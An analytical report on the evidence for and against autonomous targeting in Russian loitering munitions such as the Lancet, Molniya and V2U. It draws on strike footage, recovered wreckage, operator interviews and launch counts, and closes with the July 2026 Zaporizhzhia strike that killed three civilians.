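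EurAsian Times' *Target Acquired! Russia's Notorious Lancet Kamikaze Drone Can Now Hunt Targets* reported that the drone had identified and struck its target "without human intervention". Defence Blog, following the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, interpreted the footage as showing image processing that helped an operator aim. The footage better fits Defence Blog's interpretation, because the operator had framed the launcher before the software reacted to it, as normally happens with target lock.

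The drone's identity was also disputed. Russian Telegram channels said it was a new model, Izdeliye-53, but its wings in the footage looked like those of an ordinary Lancet. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russian forces use new drone that autonomously identifies targets* (2023), the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, dated the new model's first use to 21 October, three days after the strike. The institute also said that the model could reportedly identify different types of target and was not yet in wide use.

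By February 2024 the target lock seemed to have disappeared from Lancet videos. The journalist David Hambling noticed that no video from the previous two weeks or so showed the box or the message "target locked", and concluded that ZALA had released the software too early and then recalled it. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* put his theory to three specialists, who all found it probable. Bendett thought it accurate, but he was not fully independent because he had also spoken to Hambling for the original story. Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, said that it looked about right but doubted that independent confirmation could exist. Alternatively, ZALA could have hidden the overlay while keeping the function, or the units that published the videos could have begun recording a different screen.

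The third specialist was Stacie Pettyjohn, who directs the defence programme at the Center for a New American Security. In a report earlier that month, she had called the Lancet-3's advertised autonomous targeting "unverified" and judged that both armies were probably making only limited use of AI in their drones. She told Breaking Defense that Russian firms often make outlandish claims and that their weapons perform much less well in practice, especially in autonomy. Bendett was more hopeful. He thought the technology was feasible but needed a lot of testing, and he expected whichever side got it right to scale it up.

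Later footage suggests that ZALA kept working on it. According to SOFX, the Lancet's display began to show the names of vehicles, such as the Leopard 2 tank and the 2S1 Gvozdika self-propelled gun, in place of the generic lock message. An earlier version's lock had once slid from a vehicle to a pile of debris. That slip is useful evidence because it is unflattering, and it indicates that software was following something in the picture but not checking whether it was still a vehicle. The names suggest an improvement from target lock to target recognition, though scout drones still found the targets and directed the Lancet to them.

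### Why film cannot show who chose the target

A box that moves with a vehicle shows that software is processing the image, but not that the software is steering. As Breaking Defense notes, the box might only highlight the target for an operator who is still flying the drone. A vehicle's name on the screen is good evidence of target recognition, provided that no operator or editor typed it in. But the screen does not show how the decision to attack was made. The same label would appear whether the operator approved the target, the operator merely declined to call off the attack, or nobody was watching.

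The published videos are also a poor sample for judging autonomy. When footage comes from the Lancet's own camera, the drone's video link must have been working, so a human could have been watching. An attack that continued after the link failed would be a far better test of autonomy, but it might leave no footage. Small Wars Journal (2026) notes that autonomous weapons in general may leave neither video nor operator logs when they have little or no data link.

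Russian sources also choose which footage to publish, and they prefer successful strikes. Forbes' *Spiking The Guns* (2024) cites a report by RUSI, a British defence think tank, that noted several Lancet hits which failed to damage artillery. One Ukrainian officer had seen his gun "destroyed" several times online while it remained in working order. The footage therefore can't be used to calculate a success rate, although many hits did occur. The bias is worse for judging autonomy, because failures such as the slide onto debris reveal the most about how the software works, and manufacturers and drone units have the most reason to withhold footage of them.

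Kallenborn had warned in WIRED that it might be hard to determine when a weapon was fully autonomous. In *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, Kallenborn (2025) explains that autonomy depends mainly on software and may be just a setting on a weapon that an operator can also fly remotely, so autonomous and remotely operated weapons can look identical from outside. He argues that captured drones might provide clues, including flight logs and recorded video, although encryption or a self-destruct device can keep investigators from reading them. If a drone had no means of receiving commands, that would be strong evidence that it operated autonomously. The absence of a specialised AI chip would be strong evidence against autonomy, but the presence of one is much weaker evidence for it, since a drone whose operator makes every decision to attack can use the same hardware.

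## What wreckage, operators and launch counts show

By 2026 Ukrainian investigators had taken apart enough Russian drones to look for the clues Kallenborn described and to compare the Lancet with weapons made outside Rostec, at least one of which was more autonomous.

### The Lancet's computer and an aid called "Ira"

In March 2026 Ukraine's military intelligence service published details of the electronics found in the Lancet and the Scalpel, a loitering munition from another Russian firm. According to ArmyInform's *Ukraine's Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions*, the service concluded that an operator guides both weapons in real time. It also said Russia was trying to give the Lancet elements of autonomous targeting, using modules such as Nvidia's Jetson, a small computer for robots and machine vision. The service identified the remains of a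 drone shot down over Kyiv on 16 March as a Lancet. Lancets normally hit vehicles and guns much closer to the front, so ZALA may have upgraded the weapon, though a longer range would not by itself make it more autonomous.

Such a module is weak evidence of autonomy, as Kallenborn warned, and the hardware comparison in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026) shows why. A cheap board the size of a credit card, such as a Raspberry Pi 4, can handle camera navigation and target lock. A Jetson Orin can also detect and classify possible targets, and an operator is then supposed to confirm the choice. Removing that confirmation takes no extra hardware, and Ukrainian investigators have found Jetsons in both the operator-guided Lancet and the V2U, which has no operator.

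Better evidence about the Lancet comes from an operator interview cited in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026). The operator described an aid called "Ira", which he can switch on during the final approach and which then "takes over and does the job", even against fast armoured vehicles. He was speaking to Russian media and had no reason to play the weapon down, but he described only target lock, in which a pilot who has already begun an attack hands over the last stretch.

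Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, searched open sources for the name and found it, spelled IRRA, in descriptions of ZALA's civilian drones. The civilian software processes video on board, marks anomalies such as hot spots on energy infrastructure or the edge of a flood, and sends their coordinates to the ground. Bondar inferred that the military drones use the same software architecture. ZALA's advertising now calls the Lancet's guidance system IRRA, which confirms that the civilian and military systems share a name. It is less certain how much code they share, because a neural network trained to spot pipeline faults would need new training to recognise a howitzer.

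Bondar also writes that a reconnaissance drone first sends video to a ground control station. People there choose the target, and the station works out its coordinates and sends them to the Lancet with selected images, either before launch or before the final approach. Loading images into a loitering munition in this way is roughly what some people thought the KUB's "payload targeting image" meant, a reading that Allen rejected in 2022. In Bondar's account, however, the images show a target that people at the station have already chosen.

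The most impressive recent claim for the Lancet concerns a strike on a Magura V7, a fast Ukrainian sea drone that reportedly carried anti-aircraft missiles. Bondar initially treats such reports as a sign that AI plays a decisive part once an attack has begun. But Ukrainian technical specialists who watched the footage told CSIS that the Lancet's manoeuvres looked more like a pilot's and would be hard to reconcile with an onboard algorithm. They were judging from a video released by the Russian side, so this is expert opinion and not proof. Still, a hit on a difficult target is poor evidence of AI, since a skilled pilot can also make one.

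### What ZALA claimed for IRRA in 2026

Most of ZALA's claims in 2026 are consistent with this picture. In May a Lancet unit released a compilation of IRRA-guided strikes on a tank, two radar stations, a minivan and other vehicles. www1.ru's *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment* (2026) reports that the system keeps the weapon accurate under electronic warfare. In June ZALA told TASS at a naval show that a Lancet can finish an attack without a human if its communications fail, according to Balakirev's *Zala* (2026). Target lock would be enough for that, and finishing an attack is a much smaller claim than starting one, though the article's headline suggests an autonomous weapon.

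ZALA's website also makes only modest claims about what its drones decide for themselves. ZALA's *Russian Defense Ministry* relays a ministry account of Lancets with "semiautomatic" guidance hitting "confirmed targets" up to 100 kilometres away. In ZALA's *Intelligence reconnaissance*, the software that identifies priority targets runs on the Z-16 scout drone, which sends the data to strike units. ZALA makes its strongest claim about the Izdeliye-53, which it describes as capable of "independently detecting a target according to predetermined parameters". That claim covers detection but not the decision to attack, so it is still weaker than Kalashnikov's 2019 claim about the Lancet.

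In October 2026 ZALA demonstrated a radio link at the Tsentr-2026 exercise. Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Искусственный интеллект учится на передовой* (2026) gives its range as more than 250 kilometres and describes it as the foundation of all the firm's control systems. ZALA would have less use for such a link if its drones no longer needed operators. In November, however, it also presented Arsenal, an onboard AI platform meant to guide drones to targets without satellite navigation, according to Lenta.ru's *Дроны ZALA ударят по цели без спутниковой навигации* (2026). That claim is about navigation and doesn't specify whether a person or the software selects the target.

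### Okhotnik and Orion

The S-70 Okhotnik is a heavy attack drone from United Aircraft Corporation, a Rostec company. In October 2024, one came down in Ukrainian-held territory after a Russian fighter shot it, apparently to keep it from Ukraine after its controllers lost control. If so, the drone could not reliably return to base on its own when something went wrong, which is an easier task than choosing targets. But an engine or flight-control fault could also have kept it from returning. The wreckage contained Western electronics, which are better evidence about Russia's suppliers than about the drone's software.

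The privately held company Kronshtadt makes the Orion, a large reconnaissance and strike drone. Kronshtadt's chief executive presented a new operator workstation at the Dubai Airshow in 2021. The company said that AI would help run missions and process sensor data, and that the display would draw known objects even where the camera could not see them clearly. It also promoted swarms in which a larger drone called Grom would direct up to ten small ones and reassign their tasks in flight.

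Bondar found little evidence of the AI that Kronshtadt advertised for the Orion. Ukrainian forces have repeatedly shot Orions down, and specialists who examined the remains found many commercial American parts but no onboard computer of the kind that advanced AI usually needs. She concludes that the Orion is a conventionally piloted aircraft with limited automated assistance. The missing computer is good evidence against onboard autonomy, but weaker evidence against Kronshtadt's claims, because much of the advertised AI was supposed to run at the operator's workstation, which would not be in the wreckage.

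There is less evidence for the swarm. In 2023 Kronshtadt announced a partnership with another drone maker to write the control software, which suggests that its own attempt had failed. At the Army-2024 fair, Kronshtadt showed only a revised Grom airframe. Bondar's Ukrainian military contacts could not confirm any use of such swarms. By August 2025 industry observers thought the company was heading for bankruptcy.

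### Molniya: a simple function in large numbers

The Molniya shares its name with one of Kronshtadt's planned swarm drones, but volunteers and civilian engineers first built it in garages from foam and plywood. Reports of its use at the front began in May 2024, and the government then paid for mass production under a company called Sudoplatov. The basic version carries a few kilograms of explosive for 30 to 40 kilometres, and the twin-engined Molniya-2 reaches up to 80.

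According to Bondar, every version now in mass production has basic target lock as standard. The software follows a moving patch of high contrast in the camera image and cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor.

The Molniya is also much cheaper than the Lancet. It initially cost about $300, and a version with better optics and a satellite link costs about $5,000. Common estimates put the Lancet at around $50,000. In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets. Even at $5,000 each, the Molniyas would have cost about $11 million, compared with about $20 million for the Lancets.

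Launch counts show how often drones are used, but not how many hit anything or how often the target lock was on. They also show that Russia's most common form of AI guidance flies mostly on a drone that started in a garage, with Rostec's heavily advertised product a distant second.

### V2U and the missing radio

The V2U is a loitering munition with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms, a Jetson Orin computer and a range of roughly 40 to 60 kilometres, or more than 100 with a petrol engine. The V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had LTE modems, which could have linked them to an operator over mobile phone networks. Those from October and November had no modem or other external link, according to Bondar. They navigate by camera, with a laser altimeter to help them fly low.

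By Kallenborn's reasoning, the missing modems are much stronger evidence of autonomy than a processor is, because without a modem nobody can steer the drone, approve its target or call it off after launch. Crash damage might explain one missing modem, but it does not explain well a pattern that lasted two months.

The missing radio does not show who chose the target, so the software matters too. Bondar reports that the V2U runs a trained version of YOLOv5, a widely available neural network for finding objects in images. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to President Volodymyr Zelensky who examines downed drones, says that most of the data he recovers is encrypted. The readable part has included names of objects that Russian networks work with, including tanks, cars and locomotives, according to RT's *«Такие технологии Россия применяет давно»* (2026). A drone with no radio link and a list of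 things to attack probably chooses its own targets.

Beskrestnov's account also corrects Bondar's claim that the V2U recognises things by contrast, shape and motion rather than by category. YOLOv5 sorts objects into categories, which is consistent with his list of names. But Beskrestnov goes too far in treating the growth of the drone's storage, from 128 gigabytes to as much as 4 terabytes, as a sign of ever larger networks. A YOLOv5 network takes up less than a gigabyte, and most of the space is more likely to hold terrain images for navigation.

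The claims about group behaviour are less well supported. V2Us fly in formations of six or seven with distinctive wing markings, and Bondar suggests that they recognise each other by camera, though she says this is an inference. Observers also report that when air defences hit one drone, the others scatter and regroup, which could be coordination or a simple programmed reaction.

Her most striking example of apparent machine decision-making dates from May 2025, when seven V2Us reportedly left their planned route after detecting a group of vehicles and civilians, circled and attacked. But the physical evidence for autonomy was weakest in this period, because the drones that Ukraine recovered over the next two months still had modems. Unless someone checked the radio spectrum or the drones' logs at the time, an operator could have redirected the seven V2Us.

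### Three verdicts and a minister's description

Three assessments from these years seem to contradict each other.

| Source and date | Verdict | What it was judging |
|---|---|---|
| Institute for the Study of War, June 2025 | The AI revolution on the battlefield has not arrived | Whether either army uses AI drones at scale |
| Bendett, interviewed by Jacobsen, late 2025 | Most drones are still human-controlled | The typical drone at the front |
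| Bondar, April 2026 | Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system | Whether any Russian drone has crossed the line |

Most of the disagreement arises because the sources address different questions, which are listed in the last column. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) even describes a Russian drone that selects its own targets and needs no operator to authorise the strike. It does not name the drone, but the Jetson, coloured wings and 3-kilogram warhead match the V2U. The institute also defined AI strictly, counting target lock as machine learning and reserving "AI" for drones that can choose targets and adapt without human help.

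Its phrase "at scale" is harder to defend. The institute reported that Russia was launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day in test groups of two to six. The September figure for the Lancet averages about 13 a day. If both numbers are right, Russia was launching the experimental drone more often than the Lancet, although the counts come from different months and the first may cover only a short burst of testing.

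Timing explains some of the remaining differences between the accounts. The modems disappeared from recovered V2Us in October and November 2025, months after the institute published and around the time Samuel Bendett was interviewed. He described reports of limited AI use, with humans still overseeing decisions to attack, and had not yet seen fully autonomous swarms. Bondar could draw on evidence from the later wreckage.

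The remaining difference is about how far to trust the Ukrainian sources on the V2U, about which Bendett was cautious. Bondar monitored more than 150 Russian Telegram channels and interviewed Ukrainian soldiers and foreign specialists, but her technical case for the V2U rests on Ukrainian examinations, so her agreement with the investigators does not independently confirm their findings. "Likely" is a fair word for that evidence, but in her introduction she drops it and treats the war as having already revealed fully autonomous weapons on the battlefield, which is a little too strong.

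Russia's defence minister, Andrei Belousov, has described a more modest role for AI. On 29 June 2026 he told war correspondents that AI in drones serves mainly for image recognition with automatic target lock and for navigation. Zvezda's *Белоусов заявил, что ВС РФ создают витрину данных для применения ИИ в дронах* (2026) quotes him as saying that the army was gathering data from all its groups of forces to train the networks. His description fits the Molniya and the Lancet well. He did not mention a weapon that chooses whom to attack, although he had every opportunity to promote one. His account does not rule out the V2U, because he said "mainly" and because Russia does not acknowledge that drone.

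### The Zaporizhzhia strike

A week later, on 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times reported in August that the drone had been autonomous. The evidence, summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026), came from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, who identified the drone as a Molniya. Sudoplatov oversees production of the Molniya family, and neither the airframe nor its known maker is Rostec's. It is unclear who added the AI system. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) appeared in The Moscow Times under a picture credited to Rostec's website, which could easily mislead readers about Rostec's role.

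This Molniya differed from the mass-produced kind. It flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. The drones that investigators examined had cameras and Jetson Orin computers but no antennas for an operator. Ukrainian officials said the computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted and held terrain images and code showing which types of target it was trained to attack. Reporters saw the wreckage of two other drones from the attack and photographed the computers, which Nvidia confirmed were its products. Meduza notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. The group's hardware is therefore well documented, but the public has only the investigators' account of the hardware in the fatal drone.

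According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the operators sent the drone to a specific petrol station, where its software was to pick the final target. Its developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building and exploded before reaching a tank. The drone meets the American definition of an autonomous weapon if the tank was the target, because software selected it. If the target was the petrol station, a human selected it and the software only chose where to hit. This distinction is missing from headlines about a "fully autonomous" drone. The second reading would also place more of the responsibility on the people who programmed the flight, since they chose a civilian site.

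Bondar called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U, but those people may have been wounded rather than killed, or the cases may have been less well documented. The strike strengthens her April verdict because the investigators described a second type of drone with no operator link. It does little to resolve Bendett's concern, since the evidence again came from Ukraine.

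Russia may not have been first. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a report that Ukraine tested ten such drones near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. They supposedly cut their own communications, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some without human approval. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it. If he is right, Ukraine used an autonomous weapon against people about two years before the Zaporizhzhia strike. His account has much less physical evidence than the Russian case, although a developer would be in a position to know about his own side's secret test. Ukraine's former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has openly acknowledged tests in Crimea of drones that select their own targets, but no deaths have been reported from those tests.
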